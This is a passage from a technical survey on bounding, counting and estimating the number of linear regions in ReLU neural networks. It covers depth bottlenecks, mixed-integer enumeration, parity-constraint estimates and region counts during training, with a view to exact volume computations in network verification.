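The first l layers divide the input space into regions, and layer l's outputs on a region form the region's image. The map from inputs to these outputs is affine on each region, so the dimension of the image is the rank of the map's matrix. An inactive neuron outputs zero throughout the region, so its row of the matrix is zero. If only k neurons of layer l are active, the image therefore has at most k dimensions.

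Once the dimension of the image drops, it stays down, because each later layer applies an affine map, which cannot raise the dimension of a set. After each layer, the dimension is at most the smaller of the dimension before the layer and the number of active neurons in the layer.

When a layer's image of a region has few dimensions, later layers can cut that region into fewer pieces. If the image has d dimensions, the input can move in n₀ − d independent directions without changing the layer's outputs, so these moves switch no later neuron. If the next layer has n neurons, it cuts the region into at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) pieces, the maximum for n hyperplanes in d-dimensional space. When d is zero, every later layer is constant on the region, so none cuts it further.

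To turn this into a bound, the proof must limit how many pieces have few inactive neurons. A layer of n neurons has C(n, j) patterns with exactly j inactive neurons. Serra and colleagues assume the most favourable mix for further cutting: one piece with no inactive neurons, n pieces with one, and so on up to C(n, d) pieces with d. More active neurons allow images of higher dimension and therefore more cuts later, so the true count cannot exceed the result. Writing j_l for the number of inactive neurons in layer l and repeating the step through all layers gives

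R ≤ Σ ∏_{l=1}^{L} C(n_l, j_l),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L that satisfy

0 ≤ j_l ≤ min(n₀, n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}, n_l).

Each difference n_k − j_k is the number of active neurons in an earlier layer k. Replacing these differences with the full widths n_k gives Montúfar's bound again.

The network drawn by Serra and colleagues, with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, has 20 regions. Both 2ᴺ and Montúfar's product give 64 for it. The new bound follows from tracking the largest possible numbers of regions by the dimension of their images:

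| After layer | Dimension 2 | Dimension 1 | Dimension 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 26 | 3 | 30 |

A region with a two-dimensional image splits into four regions. One has a two-dimensional image, two have one-dimensional images, and the image of the fourth is a single point. A region with a one-dimensional image splits into three, because two points divide a line into at most three pieces. All three may keep a one-dimensional image, because each can have an active neuron. A region whose image is a single point does not split. The total after three layers is 30.

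This refinement doesn't lower the bound for the running example, which remains 50,653. In the mix of active and inactive neurons that the proof assumes, each layer has at most two inactive neurons and therefore at least six active ones, so the image stays two-dimensional throughout.

Stargalla and colleagues note that this bound applies to full-dimensional activation regions, the ones that R counts. It holds for the whole input space, and so for any box within it, because restricting the inputs cannot create regions.

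### A narrow early layer

The refinement matters more when there are many inputs and few neurons. Consider ten inputs, a first layer of four neurons and a second layer of eight. Four hyperplanes in ten dimensions can produce all 16 patterns, and a pattern with k active neurons has a k-dimensional image. The second layer then cuts the regions as follows:

| Active in layer 1 | Regions | Pieces per region | Total |
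|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 163 | 163 |
| 3 | 4 | 93 | 372 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 | 222 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is 794, the sum of the last column. Montúfar's product gives 16 × 163 = 2,608 because it treats all 16 regions as if they had four-dimensional images.

Swapping the layers, so that the first has eight neurons and the second has four, makes the bound almost five times as high. Of the 256 patterns in the first layer, 163 have at least four active neurons, and the second layer can cut each of the corresponding regions into 16 pieces. The other 93 patterns contribute 1,189 pieces, for a total of 3,797.

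Both numbers also follow from a shorter formula. If the input dimension is at least as large as both widths, the two-layer bound equals C(n₁ + n₂, 0) + … + C(n₁ + n₂, n₁). This is Zaslavsky's maximum for a single layer of n₁ + n₂ neurons with n₁ inputs, so a first layer of four neurons restricts the whole network as much as having only four inputs would.

Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. If the first layer has only one neuron, all later hyperplanes are parallel in the input space, because every later neuron depends only on that neuron's output. But with more than two layers, moving neurons to earlier layers does not always raise the bound. For four inputs, the bound is 47 with widths 3, 2 and 1, but 46 with widths 4, 1 and 1.

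The effect depends on the ReLU having an inactive state. Serra and colleagues also bounded the number of regions for networks of maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions. These units need not output zero anywhere, so the argument that inactive neurons reduce the dimension does not apply to them.

### More inputs than neurons

The advantage of depth disappears if the input has enough dimensions. When the input dimension n₀ is at least Ln, a single layer of Ln neurons can reach all 2^{Ln} activation patterns. Serra and colleagues proved that in this case a network with L layers of n neurons, where L is at least two, always has fewer regions. As L grows, the ratio of the deep maximum to the shallow maximum tends to zero.

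For the widths of the running example, the upper bound changes with the number of inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Upper bound for three layers of 8 | Maximum for one layer of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,653 | 301 |
| 3 | 804,357 | 2,325 |
| 4 | 4,330,747 | 12,951 |
| 8 | 5,900,722 | 1,271,626 |
| 24 or more | 5,900,722 | 16,777,216 |

The deep network's bound, which also limits the number of terms in the volume sum, stops growing at eight inputs because no layer has more than eight active neurons. Each term, however, is still a volume in n₀ dimensions.

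Serra and colleagues show that the maximum number of regions for a network with L layers of width n grows at least as fast as 2^{2Ln/3} when the number of inputs, n₀, is at least n/3. They also evaluate their upper bound for 60 neurons divided equally among one to six layers, and find that the depth with the highest bound decreases as the number of inputs rises.

### One more fold from the same neurons

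For a network with one input, the upper bound is the product of the numbers n_l + 1. The folding construction of 2014 falls slightly short of this bound because n neurons fold the unit interval into only n segments. Each neuron is active only to the right of its threshold, so all of them are inactive to the left of the first fold. The layer maps that whole piece to a single point, so later layers cannot divide it.

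Serra and colleagues turned one neuron around so that at least one is active everywhere. For four neurons, solving the equations in their proof gives

5 − max(0, 5 − 9x) − max(0, 13.5x − 1.5) + max(0, 9x − 3) + max(0, 9x − 7).

Between 0 and 1, this function has folds at 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 and 7/9, where it alternates between 1 and 0. Each of its five segments covers the interval from 0 to 1, and the constant 5 can go into the biases of the next layer. With at least three neurons in every layer, the construction reaches the upper bound, so the exact maximum number of linear regions for one input is ∏(n_l + 1).

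Folding each coordinate separately extends the improvement to more inputs. If every layer has at least 3n₀ neurons, the maximum number of regions is at least

∏_{l=1}^{L−1} (⌊n_l/n₀⌋ + 1)^{n₀} · Σ_{j=0}^{n₀} C(n_L, j).

In the running example, each coordinate now has five segments instead of four, so each of the first two layers makes a 5 × 5 grid. The lower bound rises from 9,472 to 25 × 25 × 37 = 23,125, and the upper bound is about 2.2 times as large. The gain is greater for four layers of six neurons, where the lower bound rises from 16,038 to 90,112.

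The formula grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, it implies that some choice of weights gives more than 10³⁴ regions, so no program could list all the terms of that network's volume sum.

### Refinements of the bound

Hinz and van de Geer generalized the method of counting regions by dimension. They list how many regions have images of each dimension, as in a row of the small table above, and multiply this list by one matrix per layer. The sum of the final list is an upper bound on the number of regions. Different assumptions about how one layer divides a space give different matrices, and the 2ᴺ bound, Montúfar's product and the bound of Serra and colleagues are all special cases.

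The matrices also show that when the input and every layer have the same odd width n, each layer added to a deep network multiplies the 2018 bound by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, half the number of patterns the layer could have. Serra and colleagues had used their own bound to derive an estimate with a factor closer to 2ⁿ⁻¹ᐟ² for large n.

Assuming that every piece has as many active neurons as possible makes the bound looser than necessary. With four lines in the plane, this assumption allows at least two active neurons in all eleven cells. But unbounded cells on opposite sides of the plane have opposite patterns, and neighbouring unbounded cells differ in exactly one neuron, so at least one cell must have fewer than two active neurons. Xie, Chen and Li (2020), in *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks*, build such restrictions into the matrices. For two inputs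 and two layers of four neurons, their recursion lowers the bound from 121 to 115. For the running example, the bound stays at 50,653 because every cell can keep a two-dimensional image even under the stricter count. Their method also covers pooling layers, which combine groups of values, and skip connections, which pass values around a layer.

Other extensions use more information about the network's structure. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks that apply the same small set of weights at many positions of an image. According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), it gives the exact maximum number of regions for one such layer and bounds for several. In *Getting Away with More Network Pruning*, Cai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) derived a bound for networks from which most connections have been removed.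 They found that choosing how many connections to remove from each layer to maximise the bound very often gave better accuracy than removing the same share from every layer.

In *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, Zanotti (2025) studies a different quantity, the maximum number of connected pieces in a function of d inputs that uses only n distinct affine formulas. This maximum is at most of order nᵈ⁺¹, where the best previous exponent was 2d. The proof uses the fact that the graph of each formula is a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, which the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut into at most C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d) facets. The graph of the whole function consists of such facets. With two inputs and 100 formulas, there are at most 495,100 pieces.

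Zanotti also constructs functions that nearly reach this order of growth. A network with few distinct formulas can therefore still have many separate linear regions. But the theorem does not involve layer widths, so it does not lower the bounds for a given architecture. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* presents new results for another type of network, but still cites the 2018 paper for the tighter bounds on deep ReLU networks.

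### Counting with a mixed-integer program

All these bounds are the same for every network of a given shape, except those that take a network's missing connections into account. To count the regions of a particular network, Serra and colleagues expressed the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be any real number.

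Each neuron has one binary variable z, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Let u be its pre-activation, p its output, and q the output of an imaginary neuron that is active when the real one is not. The constraints are

u = p − q, 0 ≤ p ≤ H·z, 0 ≤ q ≤ H′·(1 − z),

where H and H′ are constants at least as large as p and q can become on the input domain. If z is 1, q must be zero, so the output p equals u and u cannot be negative. If z is 0, p is zero and u cannot be positive. The input domain can be any bounded polytope. Every input in it yields a solution whose binary variables are its activation pattern, and every pattern that occurs appears among the solutions.

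At u = 0, both values of z satisfy the constraints, so a boundary point could add patterns that belong to no input under the usual rule. Serra and colleagues avoid this by adding a variable f that is no larger than the output of any active neuron. The solver maximises f, and the program counts a pattern only if f can be positive.

The solver uses branch and bound. It divides the possible values of the binary variables into separate cases, computes a bound for each case without the whole-number requirement, and discards the cases that contain no usable solution. In ordinary optimisation, the solver stops once it has proved that a solution is the best, but for counting it continues to search the same tree of cases until it has collected every distinct pattern.

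Smaller constants H and H′ tighten the intermediate bounds and can speed up the search. For the first layer, if the domain is a box, interval arithmetic gives the smallest valid constants directly. In later layers it may overestimate them, because the previous layer's outputs do not vary independently. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, instead find the smallest constants by solving a further mixed-integer program for each one. These calculations also identify stable neurons, which are either inactive throughout the domain and can be deleted from the program, or active throughout it and can be replaced with a linear equation.

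Stargalla and colleagues point out that this count, unlike the 2018 upper bound, includes activation regions with no volume. It can therefore exceed R for special weights.

For a volume calculation, if the unsafe output set is one polyhedron, the program could list only the patterns whose regions reach that set or its boundary. The network's outputs are variables in the program, so the set's linear inequalities can be added to the constraints. An exact sum still needs all of those patterns, and the program does not compute any region's volume.

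### Twenty-two neurons and nearly three days

Serra and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the input domain was the box in which every pixel varies between 0 and 1. The networks had two hidden layers with 22 neurons in total. For each of the 21 ways to divide the neurons between the layers, the researchers trained ten networks for 20 passes through the data and counted all the regions in each.

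They compared the average, smallest and largest counts with the bounds for each division of the neurons between the two layers. As the bottleneck effect predicts, widening the first layer and narrowing the second did not have the same effect on the counts as the reverse change. The theoretical bound is only 23 for a first layer of one neuron and a second layer of 21. With the sizes swapped, it is 4,194,303, one less than the number of conceivable patterns.

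The running times show a similar imbalance. Serra and colleagues used a commercial solver on a machine with 40 processors. Read as seconds, their median times include the following:

| Neurons in layers 1 and 2 | Median time | Approximate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 21 | 0.53 | half a second |
| 4 and 18 | 40 | 40 seconds |
| 8 and 14 | 4,500 | 1¼ hours |
| 11 and 11 | 33,000 | 9 hours |
| 14 and 8 | 110,000 | 31 hours |
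| 19 and 3 | 240,000 | 2.8 days |
| 21 and 1 | 37,000 | 10 hours |

The layout of the neurons greatly affects how long a count takes. The slowest layout took about 450,000 times as long as the fastest, even though every network had the same number of inputs and hidden neurons.

This time covers only the counting. A count that lists every pattern needs at least one step per region, and in practice the solver must also examine many cases that lead to no region. An exact violation rate for one of these digit classifiers would also require computing the volumes of polytopes in 784 dimensions. The number of regions is already an obstacle with only 22 neurons, and overcoming it would still leave the volumes to compute.

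The regions were counted to study whether their number was related to accuracy. The counts gave initial evidence that it was, among networks with at least four neurons in each hidden layer. A network with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still classify poorly.

### Estimating the count with parity constraints

Serra and Ramalingam looked for a faster way to estimate how many regions a trained network has. Their method, which comes from research on counting the solutions of logical formulas, estimates the size of a set without listing its members.

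A parity, or XOR, constraint requires that an odd number, or an even number, of k randomly chosen neurons be active. On average, it removes about half of a network's binary activation patterns. If some pattern usually remains after r random constraints, the network probably has at least about 2ʳ patterns, and if none usually remains, it probably has fewer.

Their algorithm, MIPBound, adds constraints until the mixed-integer program has no solution, then starts again with new random constraints. It records how often a solution survived each number of constraints. If solutions survive r constraints in more than half of the runs, it can calculate a probability that the number of patterns exceeds 2ʳ⁻¹. With m runs and a survival share of 1/2 + δ, this probability is at least

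1 − (e^{2δ} / (1 + 2δ)^{1+2δ})^{m/2}.

If a solution remains in every run, δ is 1/2, and 28 runs are enough for a probability above 99.5%. Finding a solution under twelve constraints in each of the 28 runs would therefore establish, at that level, that the network has more than 2,048 patterns.

Earlier methods for logical formulas solved a new problem for each number of constraints they tested, whereas MIPBound adds constraints during a single search. Each time the solver finds a pattern, the algorithm generates random constraints until one excludes it. The solver then looks for another, and the search continues until no patterns remain.

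Serra and Ramalingam tried constraints on two to five neurons, using the same 22-neuron networks. They reported the largest lower bound that held with a probability of at least 95%. On networks with many regions, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, and its values were of a similar order of magnitude to the exact counts. Exact counting could be faster for small sets of patterns, so they set the boundary between small and large networks at 2¹² = 4,096 regions.

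Parity constraints on more neurons gave better lower bounds but took longer. An odd-parity constraint on two neurons reduces to one linear equation, which requires exactly one of them to be active. For k > 2 neurons, the constraint takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ inequalities, or 16 for five neurons. The two-neuron constraints still produced curves similar in shape to those from larger constraints, which makes them useful for comparing networks.

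### An upper bound from the trained weights

The same paper also tightened the upper bound for individual networks by using their weights. A neuron with a zero or negative bias can be active only if at least one previous neuron with a positive weight to it is active. In a region where all such neurons are inactive, it stays inactive and adds no cut. Similarly, a neuron with a positive bias stays active unless a previous neuron with a negative weight to it is active.

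Serra and Ramalingam use these rules to limit how many neurons in a layer can be active when k neurons in the previous layer are active, and how many can still switch. The number that can switch replaces the full width n_l in the binomial coefficients of the 2018 bound. The limit on active neurons reduces the possible dimension of the image for all later layers.

The improvement depends strongly on the layout. The table gives the share of the gap between the 2018 bound and the exact count that the new bound closed:

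| Neurons in layers 1 and 2 | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1 and 21 | 73.1% |
| 2 and 20 | 17.8% |
| 5 and 17 | 3.9% |
| 11 and 11 | 0% |
| 17 and 5 | 1.8% |
| 20 and 2 | 44.5% |
| 21 and 1 | 98.3% |

When one layer is very narrow, a few inactive neurons can prevent many others from switching. When layer widths are more balanced, nearly every neuron in the second layer has some active neuron that could make it switch, so taking the weights into account barely tightens the bound.

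Computing the new upper bound takes a small fraction of the time needed to find the constants for the mixed-integer program. Together with the parity method, the bound can show in advance whether listing all the regions is likely to be manageable. Neither calculation lists the regions, so an exact volume sum would still require a separate search for them.

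## 2019 onward: how many regions typical networks have

The running example, with two inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons, has at least 23,125 regions for some choice of weights and only one when all its weights and biases are zero. The volume sum for an actual network depends on where its region count falls between these extremes after random initialisation and training.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of regions a random network has along a line grows in proportion to its number of neurons, regardless of depth. Later that year, in the activation patterns paper mentioned earlier, they bounded the average number of full-dimensional regions.

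### Crossings on a line

With one input, the regions are intervals, and a new one begins only where some neuron switches on or off. A neuron's pre-activation can be written as z(x) − b, where b is a constant and z(x) depends on the input, so the neuron switches where z(x) crosses b. The number of regions in an interval of inputs is therefore at most one plus the total number of crossings across all neurons.

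Suppose z zigzags across the unit interval in k equal segments with slopes of 1 and −1. Its graph stays inside a band of height 1/k. If the band lies between 0 and 1 and b is a uniform random number in that range, b falls inside the band with probability 1/k, and z then crosses the value b at k points. The average number of crossings is therefore 1, whatever the value of k. With slopes of s and −s, the average is s, as long as the band still fits between 0 and 1.

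In general, the expected number of crossings is the integral over x of the average of |z′(x)|·ρ(z(x)), where ρ is the probability density of b. If the slope |z′(x)| averages at most C_grad and ρ never exceeds C_bias, each neuron adds on average at most C_grad·C_bias regions per unit of input length, so depth raises this bound only if it makes the slopes steeper.

The composed tent map escapes this limit because the pre-activations in layer L have slopes of up to 2ᴸ⁺¹. To test how fragile such constructions are, Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a version with 3n + 4 neurons and 2ⁿ teeth. The noise destroyed most of the linear pieces, so the ball of good weights that Montúfar and colleagues described is evidently small for this network.

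*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a simplified proof in which only the biases are random. It illustrates the result with two random networks, a shallow one with 114 pieces and a deep one with 110.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, found that the expected number of breakpoints over the whole input line, divided by the number of neurons, tends to 1 as all layers become infinitely wide, for any fixed depth. They use random weights with the standard variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and random biases with standard deviation σ.

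In this limit, a neuron's pre-activations at two nearby inputs are jointly Gaussian, so their correlation determines the chance that they have opposite signs. For a neuron in layer ℓ, the expected number of switches per unit length at input x comes out as

(1/π) · √(2ℓ)·σ / (2x² + ℓσ²).

This density integrates to 1 over the whole line for every ℓ, but deeper neurons spread their switches more widely. With σ = 1, a first-layer neuron switches 0.61 times on average between −1 and 1, and an eighth-layer neuron only 0.30 times. Depth therefore slightly lowers the number of regions per neuron on a fixed range of inputs. The proof covers only one-dimensional inputs, and Kogan and colleagues leave higher dimensions open.

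### From a line to a cube

Theorem 5 of the Hanin and Rolnick paper on activation patterns covers any number of inputs. It applies to a feed-forward ReLU network with one output, no shared weights, and random weights and biases that meet four conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- Any group of biases has a density, given the values of all the weights and the other biases.
- For some constant C_grad, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most C_gradᵐ for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1.
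- For some constant C_bias, the density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most C_biasᵏ.

There are then constants δ₀ and T, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that every cube with sides longer than δ₀ satisfies

(expected number of activation regions in the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (T·N)^{n₀} / n₀! if N ≥ n₀,

where N is the number of neurons. If N ≤ n₀, the bound is 2ᴺ, which is just the number of conceivable patterns.

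The proof bounds the number of regions by counting their corners inside the cube. The part of a region inside the cube is a polytope, so it has at least one corner. Each corner lies on a k-dimensional face of the cube, for some k, at a point where exactly k neurons switch. Near that point, only these k neurons can change state, so at most 2ᵏ regions share the corner.

It remains to count the corners. For a given set of k neurons, a k-dimensional version of the crossing argument allows at most τᵏ such points per unit of k-dimensional volume, on average, where τ is a constant. There are C(N, k) sets of k neurons. A cube with sides of length δ has C(n₀, k)·2^{n₀−k} faces of dimension k, each with volume δᵏ. Multiplying these numbers and summing over k gives

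expected number of regions ≤ 2^{n₀} · Σ_{k=0}^{n₀} C(n₀, k) · C(N, k) · (τδ)ᵏ.

When a network has many more neurons than inputs, the largest power of N comes from the k = n₀ term, which corresponds to corners where n₀ neurons switch at once. There are about N^{n₀}/n₀! ways to choose those neurons, so the input dimension appears as an exponent. The proof then simplifies the sum by using a larger constant, T = 16τ.

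### Why depth drops out

Theorem 5 gives only an upper bound, with an unspecified constant T. Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that, at initialisation, the average number of regions in the whole input space should be about N^{n₀}/n₀!, without T. This is the number for a single hidden layer with the same N neurons.

Inside one region of the earlier layers, each neuron of the next layer can switch on or off only along a hyperplane perpendicular to ∇z, the gradient of its pre-activation z with respect to the input. With the standard scaling of the weights, ∇z has the same covariance matrix in every layer, and in wide layers the gradients of different neurons are only weakly correlated. A late layer's hyperplanes inside a region therefore resemble those of the first layer, so a neuron should add the same number of regions on average, whichever layer it is in.

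In the plane, this amounts to saying that the switching lines of two neurons cross about once on average, even though the lines of later neurons bend. The number of regions then follows the one-layer formula, 1 + N + C(N, 2). The running example shows how far this is from multiplying the count at every layer:

| Hidden layers of eight neurons | Average suggested by the heuristic | Upper bound over all weights |
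|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 137 | 1,369 |
| 3 | 301 | 50,653 |

The shorter formula N²/2 gives 24²/2 = 288 for the full network. The folding construction reaches about 80 times as many.

The heuristic holds only when layers are wide compared with the number of inputs. With 24 inputs, the earlier upper bound on regions for three layers of eight neurons is well below the count for a single layer of 24, so the two networks cannot have the same average number of regions.

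Unlike networks with one hidden layer, deeper networks can have more or fewer regions than the average. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects this variation more than it affects the average. Since a count cannot be negative, at most one random network in ten can have more than ten times the average number of regions, but the network being verified could be one of them.

### Exact counts during training

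Gradient descent could in principle find the rare weights that produce many regions. Hanin and Rolnick checked whether it does by counting regions exactly along lines and planes in the input space. Their program adds the neurons one at a time and keeps a list of the pieces. A neuron cuts a piece if its pre-activation has different signs at two of the piece's corners. This method finds even the smallest pieces. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that counting with evenly spaced sample points can miss them.

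In their paper on linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to classify 784-pixel MNIST digits, reaching test accuracies of 95–98%. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, using 100 lines in each of six training runs. At initialisation, the number of regions along a line was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 epochs.

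The same paper measured the distance from each of 10,000 random inputs to the nearest region boundary. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. It first grew and then shrank, which is consistent with the number of regions first falling and then rising.

Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions on the infinite plane through the origin and two random training images, averaging over five planes in each of ten training runs. The counts began near N²/2 for a network of N neurons, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20. During training they again dipped slightly, recovered and never grew exponentially.

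Ordinary digit recognition might not need many regions, so the researchers also chose tasks for which more regions should help. One task was learning MNIST with some labels replaced by random ones. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the predicted number of regions along a line was about 96. Over 40 training runs, networks that had to memorise more random labels had slightly more regions, but the increase was never more than a small factor.

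Another task was to memorise random points in the plane, each with a random binary label. Here the network has only two inputs, so the count covers the whole input space and not just a slice of it. The prediction for the same three layers of 32 neurons was

96²/2! = 4,608 regions.

The number of regions grew over 2,000 epochs, and it grew more when there were more points to memorise, except with the largest set, which the network essentially failed to learn. In a further test with 5,000 points, no learning rate raised the count above a small multiple of 4,608, and changing the scale of the initial weights had little effect. The folding bound of Serra and colleagues implies that some weights would give this architecture more than 44 million regions.

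*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) also estimates far fewer regions than its theoretical upper bound. With 128 neurons per layer, the estimated average is 4,399 regions for two layers, 6,136 for three and about 7,060 for four. The upper bound rises from 66 million for two layers to more than 4 × 10¹⁵ for four.

### The constants in the bound

These experiments support the formula N^{n₀}/n₀! but do not test the constant T. The initial biases have a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaks at about 400. T grows in proportion to this peak, so with two inputs the proven bound is well over 100,000 times larger than the heuristic value, which matches the counts.

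The gap arises because tiny biases make nearly all switching lines pass close to the origin, so the density of regions there is very high. Multiplying all biases by the same positive constant enlarges or shrinks the whole arrangement of regions without changing their total number. A count over an infinite plane can therefore differ greatly from R, which includes only regions that meet the input domain.

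If the biases are exactly zero, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that there are at most about n₀·N^{n₀−1} of these cones. For two inputs and 192 neurons, this gives at most about 384 cones, compared with 192²/2 = 18,432 regions when the biases are not zero. With tiny biases, a domain well away from the origin would intersect only regions that look like these cones.

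At initialisation, C_grad cannot be large in wide networks, because it has an upper bound that depends only on the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L. This sum is 3/8 for the running example but 6 for twelve layers of two neurons. Hanin and Rolnick note that neither C_grad nor C_bias has to stay bounded during training. They expect C_grad to stay bounded in very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights hardly move, but they had not verified all the details. For trained networks in general, the evidence that region counts are small is experimental.

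In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the biases of a trained network. They define "local complexity" as the expected area of the region boundaries per unit volume, averaged over inputs from the data distribution. The noise fixes one of the two constants, the peak density of each bias, at 1/(σ√(2π)), so only the gradients still need a bound.

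Patel and Montúfar bound the gradients by the size of the weights. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, with a strength λ. Earlier theory gives the size of the weights late in training for certain smooth networks. If the weights of a ReLU network have that size, its local complexity is at most of order log(1/λ) for a fixed architecture. The size is an assumption here, because a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere. Patel and Montúfar describe a full analysis of local complexity during training as an open problem.

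### Regions near the data

Many verification properties concern only a small neighbourhood of one input, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of regions in a ball around a data point. Their algorithm computes, layer by layer, how far each neuron's value can move while the input stays in the ball. If C neurons might change sign, the ball meets at most 2ᶜ regions. If C is zero, the ball lies in one region and the volume sum has one term.

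They tested this on MNIST images of zeros and fours, shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, with balls of radius 0.4. Over 20 epochs, the average bound fell at first and then rose, as Hanin and Rolnick's counts did. Balls around training images tended to have larger bounds than balls around arbitrary points.

Longer training adds a third phase. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. To measure the density of boundaries near an image, they moved a short distance from it in both directions along several random perpendicular axes and counted the neurons whose sign differed between any of those points. This count fell, rose, and then fell again after about 10,000 steps. Two-dimensional slices show that during the last phase the boundaries moved away from the training images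 and gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

Hanin and Rolnick may have stopped training too early to see this late fall. Twenty epochs of the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, in batches of 128, amount to about 9,400 steps. The fall may begin at a different step in a different experiment, but 20 epochs are too few to rule it out. Patel and Montúfar reproduced it in a similar network, using their own measure and initial weights twice as large as usual. They also proved an upper bound on local complexity that shrinks as the features in the hidden layers become lower-dimensional, provided the gradients stay bounded. This fits Serra and colleagues' earlier observation that later layers can divide a region into fewer pieces when its image is low-dimensional.

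The claim that region counts barely change during training therefore needs a correction for inputs near the data, where the counts decrease after long training. This decrease does not bring back the exponential counts, but where the region boundaries move may matter for a volume calculation. If a violation means a wrong label, a region that the decision boundary does not cross contributes either nothing or its entire volume. The regions it does cross need an additional cut, and late in training they are in the most finely divided part of the input space.

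### From two inputs to 784

For random networks with few inputs, these results remove the exponential growth with depth from the expected length of the volume sum. They do not remove the exponential growth with the number of inputs. The exact number of regions for one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons in general position shows how quickly that takes over:

| Inputs | Regions in the whole input space |
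|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 3 | about 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | about 8.3 × 10¹² |
| 10 | about 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 784 | about 10³⁰¹ |

For an aircraft network of the ACAS Xu type, with five inputs and 300 neurons, the heuristic gives about 20 billion regions.

In the last row of the table, the count falls short of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by less than one part in 10⁷⁰, so almost every activation pattern occurs. Theorem 5 gives no useful limit here, because even with T = 1 its bound per unit volume is 1000⁷⁸⁴/784!, or about 10⁴²¹, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

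These regions fill the whole input space, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A short calculation shows how many regions reach that box. Suppose all biases are zero and the weights are independent normal random numbers. Every hyperplane then passes through the origin, which is a corner of the box, and every region is a cone. Now add the 784 hyperplanes on which one pixel is zero. Together, the 1,784 hyperplanes divide the space into

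2 · [C(1783, 0) + C(1783, 1) + … + C(1783, 783)]

cones. By symmetry, each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of positive and negative pixel values contains the same number of them on average. The share for all-positive pixels is about 10²⁹⁴. Each of these cones contains part of the box, and sufficiently small biases cannot remove any of them. Restricting the inputs to valid images therefore still leaves about 10²⁹⁴ regions.

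The low counts on lines and planes are consistent with this. A typical line through the input space of the same network meets 1,001 regions, and a typical plane meets 500,501. Different regions on a line or plane belong to different regions of the full space, so these counts give a lower bound on the total but no upper bound.

Neither a count of regions along lines nor the density of boundaries that Patel and Montúfar measure can determine R. For example, 784 parallel hyperplanes in 784 dimensions form 785 cells, while 784 hyperplanes that each cut a different coordinate at 1/2 form 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A typical line crosses 785 cells in both arrangements. If the parallel hyperplanes all cut the unit box at right angles to one axis, the two arrangements also have the same total boundary area inside the box, 784.

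One of Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. In a square through three training images, they found on the order of 192² regions, or about 37,000. The full input space has far more. Because the first layer has only 64 neurons for 784 inputs, all 2⁶⁴ of its activation patterns occur for almost any weights, which gives at least 1.8 × 10¹⁹ regions before the other two layers divide any of them. The symmetry calculation shows that, at initialisation with zero biases, nearly all of these patterns also occur in the box of valid images. A program visiting a million regions per second would need more than 580,000 years to visit 2⁶⁴ regions.

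## 2019–2023: visiting every region of a network

A property usually restricts each input to a range, and the box formed by these ranges may intersect far fewer regions than the whole input space contains. A program that finds every region in the box can compute the violating volume exactly. Some programs start with the whole box and cut it wherever a neuron switches on or off. Others start in one region and move repeatedly to neighbouring ones. Both types construct the polytopes needed for the volume sum, whereas the mixed-integer program of Serra and colleagues listed only their activation patterns.

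### Cutting the box layer by layer

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes the cutting method for pieces stored as star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V and a polyhedron P, and contains every point c + Vα with α in P. We can represent the input domain by setting c to zero, V to the identity matrix and P to the domain itself, so that α is the input x.

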